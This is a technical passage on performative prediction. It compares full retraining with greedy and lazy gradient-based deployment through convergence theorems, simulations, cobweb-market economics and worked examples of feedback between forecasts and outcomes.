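The proofs so far assume that the operator sees the whole distribution. In greedy deploy, the operator instead observes one data point collected under the deployed model, takes one gradient step on it and deploys the updated model.

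The gradient from one data point is noisy, but on average it equals the gradient for the whole population, and the proof needs little more than that. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that its expected squared length is at most σ² + L² times the squared distance to the current best fit. Here σ² is the noise that remains even at the best fit, and L describes how much the gradient grows away from it. They obtain the recursion

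E‖θₜ₊₁ − θₛ‖² ≤ [1 − 2η(γ − εβ) + η²L²(1 + ρ)²] E‖θₜ − θₛ‖² + η²σ²,

where E denotes an average over the random data and ρ = εβ/γ, as before. The bracket has the same form as in the case without noise. The new term, η²σ², is the error that each random observation adds.

With a constant step size, this error never disappears. Each update removes more error than the noise adds while the model is far from the stable one, but the two effects balance once it is close and there is little error left to remove. Suppose individual watch times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. With η = 0.2, the platform's forecast keeps fluctuating around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.6 minutes. With η = 0.02, this falls to 1.4 minutes, but the forecast takes about ten times as long to get close to 20. Feedback makes the fluctuation worse because it weakens the pull towards the stable forecast. Without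 feedback, the standard deviation at η = 0.2 would be 3.3 minutes.

The operator can avoid this floor by shrinking the step size over time. Suppose the step at observation k is 1/(Ak), where A = γ − εβ, and the expected squared error is C/k for some constant C. By the recursion, for large k, the next update removes about 2C/k² of squared error and the noise adds σ²/(A²k²). The squared error must fall by about C/k² to reach C/(k + 1), which happens if C = σ²/A². The squared error therefore falls in proportion to 1/k, and the typical distance to the stable model in proportion to 1/√k.

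The theorem has the same form. With steps of 1/(Ak + 8L²/A), Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the expected squared error after k observations is at most

max(2σ², 8L²‖θ₁ − θₛ‖²) / (A²k + 8L²).

The additional 8L²/A keeps the first steps short enough not to overshoot.

This is the same 1/k rate as for fixed data, but the constant can be much larger. After 10,000 viewers, the typical error in the video forecast is about 0.2 minutes, compared with 0.1 if watch times did not respond to the forecast. Since accuracy improves with the square root of the number of viewers, the platform needs four times as many to reach the same accuracy. If ε were 0.9, it would need 100 times as many.

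Greedy deploy avoids the enormous samples that the original finite-sample theorem required, but it needs many deployments. A website might update a forecast after every viewer, but a bank is unlikely to change its lending model after every applicant. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore also analyse lazy deploy, which takes many gradient steps between deployments.

The schedule also depends on ε, which the operator usually does not know. An operator who ignores feedback would naturally choose steps of 1/(γk). By the recursion, these steps still give a 1/k rate if ρ is below ½. But with ρ = 0.9, the squared error can fall as slowly as k^(−0.2), so halving it can take 32 times as many observations. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* uses the schedule 1/(γk) without assuming anything about how the population responds, but its guarantee applies to a mixture of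 the deployed models, not the last one.

According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, Drusvyatskiy and Xiao extended the convergence results to other stochastic methods. One of them, the clipped gradient method, limits the length of each gradient so that a single extreme observation cannot move the model far.

### Losses that are not convex

When the loss is not convex, as with neural networks, the current data may have several best fits or many local ones. The distance to "the" stable model then no longer measures progress. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, were the first to analyse greedy deploy in this setting, and they aimed for a weaker result. They call a model δ-stationary performatively stable if

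‖∇Risk(θ, D(θ))‖² ≤ δ.

A small change to such a model's parameters would barely improve its fit to the data it produces, but a very different model might still fit those data much better.

Their proof splits each round into two parts. While the data stay fixed, a gradient step lowers the risk on average by at least about (η/2)‖g‖², apart from a noise term that becomes negligible for small steps. Deploying the new model then shifts the data, which can raise the risk. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of movement in the data, the rise is at most Kε times the length of the step, or roughly Kεη(‖g‖ + σ), where σ is now the standard deviation of the gradient noise.

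Once the gradient norm ‖g‖ is small, the possible rise can cancel the fall. Both are proportional to the step size η, so a smaller step does not prevent this. After T steps, the bound on the average squared gradient has one term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and another, of order εσ + ε², that does not shrink with T. The εσ term arises because gradient noise also moves the model, and every movement shifts the data. Averaging the gradient over more observations reduces the εσ term but not the ε² term.

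This bound has no threshold such as ε < γ/β. It does not contradict the examples of divergence because, as Li and Wai explain, their theorem instead requires the loss to be bounded or to change at a bounded rate with the data, and many strongly convex losses meet neither condition. The bound also weakens as feedback grows. For a large ε, the permitted gradient can be so large that almost any model satisfies the bound.

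Li and Wai's experiments support part of the theory. In a synthetic classification task with 800 data points and ten features, they ran a million updates at ε = 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 2. The squared gradient fell quickly and then levelled off, at higher values for larger ε. They also trained a spam filter, a neural network with 3,421 parameters, on 4,601 emails whose simulated senders adapted to it. The filter came close to a stationary stable model, but changing ε from 0 to 10 or 100 made little difference, which they suspect is due to how they simulated the senders. This experiment therefore does not confirm that the remaining error grows with feedback.

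*SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, 2025) removes the noise from this floor with variance reduction, which uses an occasional accurate gradient to correct the noisy ones in between. The shrinking part of the bound falls in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many steps instead of a hundred times as many. The remaining part comes from feedback alone and stays at order ε² + ε⁴, however many steps are taken and however noisy the individual gradients are.

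For neural networks, Li and Wai require only ordinary gradient steps, while Mofakhami and colleagues assume perfect refits for full retraining. However, Li and Wai guarantee only an approximately stationary model. Some losses are not strongly convex but still allow fast gradient descent on fixed data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey listed whether retraining converges under such weaker conditions as an open question.

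### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues were also the first to compare the two procedures directly, using the credit-scoring simulator in which applicants can alter three of their ten features. The simulator contains 18,357 cases from a public credit data set, of which 45% ended in default, and every feature is scaled to mean zero and variance one. The bank estimates the probability of default using logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters.

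In each round, the simulated applicants start from their original features and respond only to the current model. Manipulating their features changes how they look to the bank but not whether they default. Perdomo and colleagues treated the 18,357 cases as the entire population, so there was no sampling noise.

The experiments used sensitivities of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Both procedures converged for small values and diverged for large ones. Gradient steps needed many more rounds, and the plots cover about 3,000 of them, compared with about 60 for full retraining. The incremental procedure therefore needed many more deployments, but not necessarily 50 times as much computation, because each full refit was itself a long series of gradient steps on fixed data.

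The plots show the distance between successive models, which makes the gradient procedure look better than it is, because a small step produces a small change even when the model is far from stable. In the video example, the first update changes the forecast by only 1 minute when the error is 10 minutes.

Convergence extended far beyond what the theory guaranteed. For full retraining, only ε = 0.01 was below the threshold γ/β, about 0.011 on the original data. None of the gradient runs satisfied the condition in the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, and the later theorem does not cover them either. At ε = 0.01, the later theorem requires a step size of about 0.0003 or less, but the runs used 2/(β + γ), about 0.4.

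The margin can be large. In a follow-up experiment, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used the version of the simulator in WhyNot, an open-source simulation package, and found the stable model by running full retraining until it converged. Retraining converged even at ε = 100, which is more than 8,000 times γ/β.

One reason for the margin is that γ describes the flattest part of the loss. Logistic loss is almost flat for extreme parameters, so the value of 0.054 comes entirely from the penalty, but the data add curvature near the models the bank deploys. The simulated applicants may also be unusually easy to handle, because the simulation shifts everyone's features by the same amount, which preserves the differences between people who default and people who don't. Real applicants differ in how much they can manipulate their features, so the simulation is weak evidence that a real bank would have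 the same margin.

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, repeated the comparison with robust variants of both procedures, which train on the least favourable data close to the observed sample. Full minimisation converged within 20 rounds at every ε they tried (1, 10, 60 and 100), although with larger oscillations at higher values. Gradient steps were slower throughout, and at ε = 100 the model oscillated within a region instead of settling.

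Here incremental updates were less stable than full retraining, likely because they used a fixed step size of 0.01. Strong manipulation can make feature values large, which increases the curvature of the loss. A feature value of 30 can give logistic loss a curvature of 225, and then any step size above about 0.009 overshoots the minimum by more each time, even on fixed data. An exact refit avoids this problem because it finds the minimum whatever the curvature. Perdomo and colleagues instead recalculated β for each sensitivity and adjusted the step size to match.

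## How the direction of the feedback changes which procedure is stable

A model with one parameter is enough to separate the two procedures. Let θ be a forecast, and suppose that deploying it leads to an average outcome of a + bθ. The constant a covers everything that does not depend on the forecast, and b is the feedback coefficient. The loss is half the squared error, so γ and β are both 1. Unless b is exactly 1, there is one stable forecast:

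θₛ = a/(1 − b).

Full retraining deploys the latest average outcome as the next forecast. A gradient step moves the forecast by η times the gap between the average outcome and the forecast. Subtracting θₛ from both sides of each rule gives the new error:

Full retraining: θₜ₊₁ − θₛ = b(θₜ − θₛ)

Gradient step: θₜ₊₁ − θₛ = [1 − η(1 − b)](θₜ − θₛ)

The error shrinks to zero if its multiplier is strictly between −1 and 1. Full retraining is therefore stable when b is strictly between −1 and 1. Gradient steps are stable when b is below 1 and η is below 2/(1 − b), with no lower limit on b.

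| Feedback coefficient b | Multiplier under full retraining | Multiplier under gradient steps, η = 0.2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Both settle, full retraining faster |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Full retraining swings ever wider, gradient steps settle |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.04 | Both run away, gradient steps more slowly |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated this model with normally distributed outcomes, but only with positive coefficients such as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Both procedures converge in that range, so their experiments could not show the difference in the second row.

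A road with b = −1.5 illustrates that row. Suppose trips take 100 − 1.5θ minutes on average when the forecast is θ, so the stable forecast is 40. Starting from 42, full retraining deploys 37, 44.5 and 33.25, and the swings keep growing. If the service restricts its forecasts to between 30 and 50 minutes, retraining eventually alternates between those limits. Trips take 55 minutes on average when the forecast is 30 and 25 minutes when it is 50, so both forecasts are wrong by 25 minutes. Gradient steps from 42 with η = 0.2 give 41, 40.5 and 40.25.

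The position of the stable forecast relative to the refit explains the difference. In this model, a gradient step moves the forecast a fraction η of the way to its refit. When b is −1.5, the refit overshoots the stable forecast, which lies 40% of the way from the current forecast to the refit. A step of 0.2 covers half the distance to the stable forecast, a step of 0.4 reaches it, and a step above 0.8 ends up on the other side, farther away than it started. When b is 1.2, the stable forecast lies in the opposite direction from the refit, so every positive step moves the forecast away from the stable one.

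Small steps therefore stop oscillation, but they only slow an error that keeps growing in one direction. With b = 1.2, full retraining doubles the error in about 4 rounds, while gradient steps take about 18 updates with η = 0.2 and 174 with η = 0.02. The delay may give an operator time to notice the problem, but it can also make the drift harder to detect.

The operator can tell which problem they have from the updates. Under full retraining, changes that alternate in direction indicate a negative b. Under gradient steps, successive changes have the ratio r = 1 − η(1 − b), which gives b = 1 − (1 − r)/η. For example, a ratio of 0.5 with η = 0.2 means that b = −1.5. When steps are small, this estimate is sensitive to errors in the ratio. At η = 0.2, an error of 0.1 in the ratio changes the estimate of b by 0.5.

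### Why the worst-case limit is the same

These results are consistent with the shared limit of ε < γ/β, which is ε < 1 in this model. If deployment shifts only the average outcome, the sensitivity ε is the absolute value of b, so a guarantee for every population with ε = 1.5 must cover both b = 1.5 and b = −1.5. Full retraining fails in both cases. Gradient steps fail only when b = 1.5, but that is enough to rule out the guarantee for them too.

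The general proof for gradient steps also does not account for the sign of the feedback. It subtracts εβ from γ, as if the shifted data always weakened the pull towards the stable model. In the one-parameter model, the strength of that pull is 1 − b. With b = −1.5, the pull is 2.5, but the proof's lower bound is −0.5. When feedback is self-negating, the shifted data add a bias in the same direction as the gradient on the stable model's data, so gradient steps can fail to converge only by overshooting.

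### Models with features

Hardt proves conditions for both procedures that have the same asymmetry when the loss includes no penalty on large predictions. The condition for full retraining is again that b lies between −1 and 1. For gradient steps, Hardt analyses greedy deploy with a linear model. The average outcome for a person with features x is a fixed linear function of x plus b times the deployed prediction. If b is below 1 and

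η ≤ 2/((1 − b)R²),

where R is the greatest length a feature vector can have, the expected squared error after one update is at most

1 − κ[2(1 − b)η − (1 − b)²R²η²]

times the old squared error, plus a noise term proportional to η². The constant κ is a lower bound on the mean square of the features in any direction. If the only feature is the constant 1, both κ and R are 1, and the expression becomes [1 − η(1 − b)]², the square of the multiplier in the table. With suitably shrinking steps, the noise also fades and the model converges to the stable one.

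Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' running example fits this form. Each day, a service forecasts the travel time on a fixed route based only on whether it is raining. The model has two parameters, the usual travel time and the extra delay in rain. Each extra minute in the forecast shortens the trip by ε minutes, so b = −ε. They assume ε is below 1, in which case full retraining also converges.

Suppose instead that ε is 1.5 and it rains on half of all days. Full retraining multiplies the errors in both parameters by −1.5. The longest feature vector is (1, 1), on a rainy day, so R² = 2 and Hardt's condition allows steps up to 0.4. With η = 0.2 and no noise, each incremental update shrinks one combination of the two errors to 35% of its size and another to 90%. The combination that shrinks more slowly is mostly error in the rain delay, which the model can learn only by comparing wet days with dry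 ones.

A gradient step, unlike a refit, depends on how often it rains. This difference can make gradient steps unstable unless b is the same for every combination of features.

Hardt also considers full retraining when b varies with x. Suppose a service keeps a separate forecast for each road and uses the same step size, η, for all of them. Full retraining settles on every road only if every b lies between −1 and 1. Gradient steps settle only if every b is below 1 and η is small enough for the road with the most negative b. If one road has b = −9, η must be below 0.2. On another road with b = 0.5, each update then removes less than a tenth of the error, whereas a refit would remove half. A shared step size can therefore slow correction on roads where full retraining would be stable.

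The one-sided condition also applies to some yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a bank predicts the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Hardt shows that if the true log-odds are a + bθ when the bank predicts θ, full retraining with logistic loss follows the same formula as before. The gradient is

σ(θ) − σ(a + bθ),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. When b is below 1, this gradient has the same sign as the error, so a small step always reduces the error. Since the slope of σ never exceeds ¼, any step size below 8/(1 − b) works. For self-fulfilling default predictions, the important question is still whether b is below 1, and shrinking the step doesn't change the answer.

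### Flat losses and sudden responses

Two examples that Perdomo and colleagues used to show the limits of full retraining have different results under gradient steps. In one, the loss is a straight line,

ℓ = βyθ,

with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y that always equals ε times the deployed θ. If the operator deploys θ = 0.3 and ε is 0.1, then y = 0.03. Because y is positive, the loss is lowest at θ = −1, which full retraining deploys next. Now y is negative, so the next refit is 1, and the model alternates between the two limits forever. A smaller ε makes no difference, because a straight line with even a tiny slope reaches its lowest point at an end of the range.

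The gradient, by contrast, shrinks with y. It equals βεθ, so each update multiplies θ by 1 − ηεβ. With β = 1, ε = 0.1 and η = 1, the multiplier is 0.9 and the model approaches 0, the only stable model. The updates converge for any η below 2/(εβ). Because the loss has no curvature, only the feedback moves the model towards 0, so convergence is slow when the feedback is weak. With ε = 0.001 and η = 1, halving θ takes about 693 updates.

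Reversing the feedback, so that y = −εθ, removes this advantage. A positive θ now produces a negative y, which favours a larger θ. Full retraining jumps to 1 and stays there, while gradient steps climb to 1 gradually. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used this direction of feedback to prove that gradient steps can fail without strong convexity, whereas the example from Perdomo and colleagues uses the opposite direction. For a general guarantee, full retraining needs strong convexity to prevent large jumps, and gradient steps need it to overcome self-fulfilling feedback.

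In the other example, a forecast θ lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. This simplifies the case of a physician who treats every patient whose predicted risk reaches a certain level, with a treatment that always works. No stable forecast exists, and full retraining alternates between 0 and 1, predicting the wrong outcome every time.

With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate η, a gradient step multiplies a forecast of at least ½ by 1 − η and moves a lower forecast a fraction η of the way to 1. An update can therefore carry the forecast past ½ by at most η/2. Once the forecast is within η/2 of ½, it stays in that range and crosses ½ at every update. With η = 0.1, it remains between 0.45 and 0.55. Steps that shrink over time would bring it ever closer to ½, but ½ is not stable, because deploying exactly ½ makes every outcome 0.

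Neither sequence converges, but the gradient forecasts nearly form a stable mixture, like the even mixture of 50% and 49.9% described earlier. The best single forecast for their pooled outcomes is ½, which has an average squared error of 0.25, and the gradient forecasts have nearly the same error when η is small. Both procedures produce equal numbers of zeros and ones, but the forecasts from full retraining have an average squared error of 1, while a constant forecast of ½ would have had an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes.

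In an example from Farina and Perdomo, the data value z is 1 when the deployed θ is zero or positive and −1 when it is negative, and the loss is 1 + zθ. An even mixture of the models −*a* and *a* has an average loss that exceeds that of the best single model on the pooled data by *a*. Full retraining alternates between −1 and 1, so its excess loss is 1. Gradient steps with step size η end up alternating between two models η apart, one on each side of zero, so their excess is η/2. Smaller steps can bring the excess as close to zero as the operator wants, although no mixture reaches zero exactly.

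If the threshold is self-fulfilling, incremental updates are no more stable than full retraining. Suppose the outcome is 1 for forecasts of at least ½ and 0 for lower ones. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are then both stable. Both procedures move towards whichever is on the same side of ½ as the first forecast, and full retraining reaches it in one round.

### The cobweb market

Economists studied the same distinction long before machine learning, in a model of farmers who must choose how much to grow before they know the price. If they expect a high price, they grow more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Bao and Duffy (2016), in *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, use a version in which the price is

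a + b × (expected price),

plus a small random shock. The coefficient b is minus the slope of supply divided by the slope of demand. It is below −1 whenever supply responds to a price change more strongly than demand does, so strong self-negating feedback is an ordinary possibility here. Economists call this model the cobweb, after the pattern that the successive prices and quantities trace on a supply-and-demand diagram.

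Farmers with naive expectations assume the next price will equal the last one. This is full retraining on the latest data, and it converges only if b is between −1 and 1. With a = 60 and b = −2, the equilibrium price is 20, but Bao and Duffy note that naive expectations make the price alternate between 0 and 60. The swings stop growing because the price cannot fall below zero.

Farmers with adaptive expectations correct their forecast by a fraction η of their latest error. In the one-parameter model, this correction is a gradient step, and repeating it converges for b = −2 if η is below ⅔. A forecaster who uses the average of all past prices also makes partial corrections, which shrink as prices accumulate. Without the shocks, a forecaster who starts at 25 sees prices of 10, 40 and 10, and their average of 20 correctly predicts the next price. Bao and Duffy cite a proof by the economists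 George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja that this kind of learning converges whenever b is below 1.

Evans and Honkapohja's theory gives names to the two conditions. Let T(θ) be the average outcome when everyone expects θ. An equilibrium is expectationally stable, or E-stable, if expectations that follow

dθ/dτ = T(θ) − θ

return to it after a small disturbance. The variable τ is a notional time, which need not match the calendar. An equilibrium is iteratively E-stable if repeatedly replacing θ with T(θ) returns to it. For T(θ) = a + bθ, E-stability requires only that b is below 1, while iterative E-stability requires b to be between −1 and 1. Small gradient steps approximate the continuous path, and full retraining follows the iteration.

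Forecasters can also carry out this iteration by reasoning alone. In the economist Roger Guesnerie's theory of eductive learning, they know the price equation and know that the others are rational. With a = 60 and b = −0.5, nobody expects a price above 60, so nobody should expect one below 30. That rules out prices above 45, then prices below 37.5, and the limits converge to 40. These limits are the forecasts that full retraining would produce starting from 0. With b = −2, the first lower limit is 60 + (−2) × 60 = −60, which rules out nothing, so the reasoning can go no further. In a market with very many firms, eductive learning therefore also requires b to be between −1 and 1.

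Bao and Duffy tested these conditions in an Amsterdam laboratory, where they showed 176 people the price equation and paid them for accurate price forecasts over 50 periods. Earlier experiments with linear cobweb markets had kept b between −1 and 1, where even naive expectations converge. Bao and Duffy set b to −0.5, −0.9, −2 and −4 in different markets. One person's forecast determined the price in 53 markets, and the average of three people's forecasts determined it in another 41.

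When one person controlled the forecast, the average forecast approached the equilibrium at all four values of b. At b = −2, the variance of the forecasts fell from 173 in the first 25 periods to 0.13 in the last 25. With three forecasters and b = −4, only a minority of markets converged within 50 periods. According to Bao and Duffy, eductive learning with three firms converges only if b is between −3 and 1, so the three-forecaster treatment with b = −4 was the only one in which adaptive learning predicted convergence and eductive learning did not.

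Participants showed little sign of naive expectations, and most were classified as either adaptive or eductive learners, in roughly equal numbers. They were not following a fixed update rule and could calculate the equilibrium from the equation, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about retraining. But the failures at b = −4 show that a stable equilibrium does not guarantee convergence if the corrections are too large. At that value, a group that consistently corrects its average forecast by more than 40% of the error moves farther from equilibrium each time.

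### When gradient steps are less stable

With one parameter, sufficiently small steps always converge if the average outcome varies continuously with the forecast and its slope is bounded. Let L be the steepest slope of T in either direction. If η is at most 1/(1 + L), raising the current forecast never lowers the next one. The sequence therefore never reverses direction, and within a bounded range it must approach a stable forecast. That forecast may be far from where the sequence started, or at a limit of the range.

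A model with two parameters can circle around the stable model, and gradient steps can then fail even when full retraining succeeds. The following example is an original calculation with coefficients chosen to show this effect.

A video platform makes two watch-time forecasts, one for music and one for news. Let u and v be the distances of these forecasts from their stable values. After deployment, average watch times differ from those stable values by

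1.2u − v for music and 0.74u − 0.2v for news.

Raising the music forecast increases watch time for both kinds of video, while raising the news forecast draws viewers away from music and slightly lowers watch time for news. Music gets ten times as many views, so its squared errors have ten times the weight in the loss. With θ = (u, v), the outcomes are z = Mθ and the loss is

½(θ − z)ᵀH(θ − z),

where M has rows (1.2, −1) and (0.74, −0.2), and H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1.

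Full retraining replaces θ with Mθ. Starting from (1, 0), it produces (1.2, 0.74), (0.7, 0.74), (0.1, 0.37) and (−0.25, 0). Every four rounds, the error changes sign and shrinks to a quarter of its size. The eigenvalues of M, which describe how repeated multiplication by M stretches and rotates the error, are ½ ± ½i. Their modulus, or absolute size, is about 0.71, so the error shrinks by about 29% per round on average.

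The gradient is H(I − M)θ, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix H(I − M) has rows (−2, 10) and (−0.74, 1.2). Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is −0.8, and its determinant is 5, so its eigenvalues are −0.4 ± 2.2i. An update with step size η therefore multiplies the error by complex numbers whose squared modulus is

(1 + 0.4η)² + (2.2η)² = 1 + 0.8η + 5η².

This exceeds 1 for every positive η, so the forecasts spiral outward at any step size. The average growth is about 6.3% per update with η = 0.1 and 0.4% with η = 0.01. A smaller step only slows the spiral here, whereas it might have stopped the oscillation in the robust credit-scoring experiment described earlier.

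Full retraining is stable here and gradient steps are not, because gradient steps update the two forecasts at different speeds. On its own, the music forecast would diverge, since raising it by one minute increases music watch time by 1.2 minutes. The news forecast counteracts this. When the music forecast is too high, news watch time rises, the news forecast follows, and music watch time falls. Full retraining updates both forecasts completely, so this correction comes in time. Gradient steps move the music forecast ten times as fast as the news forecast, relative to their errors, so the correction comes too late. Small steps would work if music had less than six times the weight of news.

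The example is consistent with the earlier theorems. With γ = 1, β = 10 and ε of about 1.7, εβ/γ is about 17, so neither procedure has a general guarantee. Hardt's result for gradient steps assumes the same b in every direction, which excludes such cases. For full retraining, Hardt allows a matrix of feedback effects and shows that convergence from every starting point requires all its eigenvalues to have a modulus below 1. M meets this condition.

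The platform can fix the problem by dividing each forecast's gradient by its weight in the loss. Each forecast then moves the same fraction η of the way to its refitted value, and the procedure converges for any η below 2.

When the refit is a linear function of the deployed model plus a constant, repeatedly moving a fraction η of the way to the full refit converges whenever full retraining does. For each eigenvalue μ of the refitting map, full retraining multiplies the corresponding error by μ, while a partial move multiplies it by 1 − η + ημ. If μ has a modulus below 1 and η is between 0 and 1, the second multiplier also has a modulus below 1. An ordinary gradient step lacks this guarantee because the curvature of the loss can change the step's direction as well as its length.

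## How far to move before each deployment

An operator can also take several gradient steps on the same data before deploying. In the one-parameter model, where a forecast θ leads to an average outcome of a + bθ, each step covers a fraction η of the remaining distance to the current risk minimiser. The data do not respond until the next deployment, so this target stays where it is. After K steps, the model has covered the share

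s = 1 − (1 − η)ᴷ

of the way, and deploying it multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by

1 − s(1 − b).

With K = 1, the share is η and the operator is making incremental updates. As K grows, s approaches 1 and the multiplier approaches b, which is full retraining. The two procedures are therefore the ends of one scale. With η = 0.2, the multipliers are:

| Steps per deployment | Share covered | b = 0.5 | b = −1.5 | b = 1.2 |
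|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.60 | −0.98 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.08 | 1.17 |
| Full refit | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 1.20 |

On the road with b = −1.5, two steps per deployment work best, removing 90% of the error each round. Seven steps still converge, but the error changes sign every round and shrinks by only about 2%. Eight steps diverge. Every additional step helps when b = 0.5 and does harm when b = 1.2.

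The ideal share is 1/(1 − b), which puts the next deployment exactly on the stable forecast. For the road, it is 0.4. For b = 0.5, it is 2, so the operator should move twice the distance to the refit. Such accelerated retraining is risky if b is uncertain, because a share of 2 would double the error every round if b were really −0.5. For b = 1.2, the ideal share is −5, which means moving away from the refit.

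With several parameters, gradient steps cover a different share of the distance in different directions, because they finish sooner where the loss curves more sharply. Taking more steps per deployment can then stabilise a system instead of destabilising it. In the earlier example of music and news forecasts, gradient steps spiralled outward while full retraining converged. With η = 0.1, one step refits the music forecast completely but moves the news forecast only a tenth of the way. With three steps per deployment, the errors still grow by about 0.5% per round, but with four they shrink by about 2%.

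The result is different when the loss has no curvature. *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) plots the model in training on one axis and the model the data respond to on the other. Training moves the point along the first axis only, and deployment brings it back to the diagonal, where the two models are the same. In one example, the loss is zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the average of z rises with the deployed θ. As with the straight-line loss described earlier, full retraining did not converge, but single gradient steps did, because they never moved the point far from the diagonal.

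Suppose z averages 0.2 + 0.5θ, so the stable model is −0.4. With η = 0.2, taking K gradient steps before each deployment multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1K, unless the steps reach a limit of the range. Ten steps from 0 land exactly on −0.4, but with twenty or more, the model never settles. The steps don't shorten as they accumulate because the loss has no minimum inside the range for them to approach.

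### Lazy deploy

Lazy deploy, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues introduced alongside greedy deploy, takes many steps per deployment, each on one new observation. In round k, the operator deploys θₖ, trains a copy for n(k) steps on data collected under θₖ, and then deploys the trained copy. The data distribution is fixed within a round, so each round is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The step size at observation j is 1/(γj + 8L²/γ), where L describes how much the gradient grows with distance from the best fit. Unlike the schedule for greedy deploy, this formula does not contain ε.

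Their theorem requires ρ = εβ/γ to be below 1 and n(k) to be at least n₀kᵅ, where α is any positive number and n₀ is large enough. The expected squared distance to the stable model after k rounds is then at most roughly

cᵏ‖θ₁ − θₛ‖² + M/kᵅ,

where c is slightly larger than ρ². The first term is the starting error, which shrinks as quickly as it would under full retraining. The second exists because each refit uses limited data, and it falls as the rounds get longer. The constant M is proportional to 1/(1 − c), since an error in one refit also shifts the data for later ones.

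To bring the expected squared error down to δ, greedy deploy needs on the order of 1/δ observations and as many deployments. Lazy deploy needs about δ^(−1/α) deployments and δ^(−(α+1)/α) observations. Making the squared error 100 times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many of both with greedy deploy. Lazy deploy saves deployments only if its rounds lengthen quickly. With α = 4, it takes about 3 times as many deployments and 316 times as many observations. With α = 1, it takes 100 times as many deployments and 10,000 times as many observations, so its bound is no better than greedy deploy's on either count.

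A newer method, from *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), needs even fewer deployments because it averages predictors. It divides n observations equally among about 2·log n/log(1/ρ) rounds of full retraining. The first half of the rounds removes the influence of the starting model. The method then averages the predictors from the second half, so that their sampling errors partly cancel. With a million observations, this means 41 rounds of about 24,000 observations each if ρ = 0.5, and 265 rounds if ρ = 0.9.

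Apart from logarithmic factors, the typical error of the average is proportional to 1/((1 − ρ)√n). Greedy deploy's error depends on n and ρ in the same way, but it would deploy a million models. The two theorems measure error differently, so their constants are not comparable. Still, frequent deployment does not seem necessary for using data efficiently.

### How few deployments can suffice

Some limits apply no matter how much the operator trains between deployments. Khorsandi and colleagues constructed a population in which each parameter affects the data for itself and for the next parameter. If training starts with only the first parameter in use, each deployment brings in one more, so part of the error always lies in parameters that training has not reached. They proved that the error of retraining on such a problem can fall no faster than in proportion to (ρ/2)ᵗ after t rounds, and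 the same argument covers gradient steps. With ρ = 0.5, these methods can reduce the error at most fourfold per deployment in the worst case, while full retraining guarantees a twofold reduction.

For arbitrary populations, the number of parameters d matters more. Farina and Perdomo's procedure needs roughly d·log(1/τ) deployments to find a stable mixture with an excess loss of τ. It computes the same gradient as an incremental update but has no step size. The gradient at a deployed model rules out the half of the parameter space that lies uphill, and the next deployment goes near the middle of what remains. With one parameter, this means halving an interval.

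They also proved that this is close to the minimum. When τ is below about 1/d, any method, even a randomised one, needs on the order of

min(1/τ², d·log(1/τ))

deployments in the worst case. The proof hides an ordinary optimisation problem inside a population. Deploying θ produces data that reveal the height and slope of an unknown convex function at θ, and nothing else. The average of a stable mixture is then close to the function's minimum, so known limits on finding minima apply to deployments too. More data from the same deployment would only repeat what the operator already knows.

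The procedure needs about 1/τ² observations per deployment, or about 1/(γτ) if the loss is strongly convex. Farina and Perdomo do not know whether the total number of observations could be lower, or whether using fewer deployments necessarily requires more data. Their procedure may be unnecessary where feedback is weak, because full retraining with ρ = 0.5 reduces the error a hundredfold in seven rounds, regardless of the number of parameters.

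### Greedy and lazy deploy in experiments

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues first compared greedy and lazy deploy on estimating an average, and found that greedy deploy did better when feedback was weak and lazy deploy did better when it was strong. Outcomes were normally distributed with mean 10 + εθ and standard deviation 0.1, where θ is the forecast and ε is the sensitivity. They tested sensitivities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, repeated each experiment 30 times, and started every run from a forecast of 10. Round k of lazy deploy lasted for k observations.

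The step sizes account for much of this. The table gives the typical distance from the stable forecast after 50,000 observations, calculated from the two schedules with L = 1 (the value for this loss) rather than measured in the experiment.

| ε | Stable forecast | Greedy deploy, 50,000 deployments | Lazy deploy, about 315 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 0.0008 | 0.006 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
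| 0.9 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.013 |

At ε = 0.2, both procedures remove nearly all of the starting error. The remaining error is mostly noise under lazy deploy, and about half noise and half starting error under greedy deploy. Greedy deploy has less noise because it in effect averages over all 50,000 observations, while the last refit of lazy deploy uses only about 315. At ε = 0.9, the starting error is 90 and greedy deploy removes it slowly. Its step size is 10/(k + 800), so the first step is about 0.012, and feedback cancels nine tenths of the progress that step would make on fixed data. Halving the error takes 800 observations. Lazy deploy removes close to 10% of the error at each deployment once its rounds are long enough.

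The 800 in the greedy schedule protects against overshooting on less well-behaved problems. Replacing it with 10 would reduce the final error at ε = 0.9 from 1.4 to about 0.02, close to lazy deploy's result. So the experiment is weaker evidence against frequent deployment than it looks, and it counts more against the theorem's cautious schedule.

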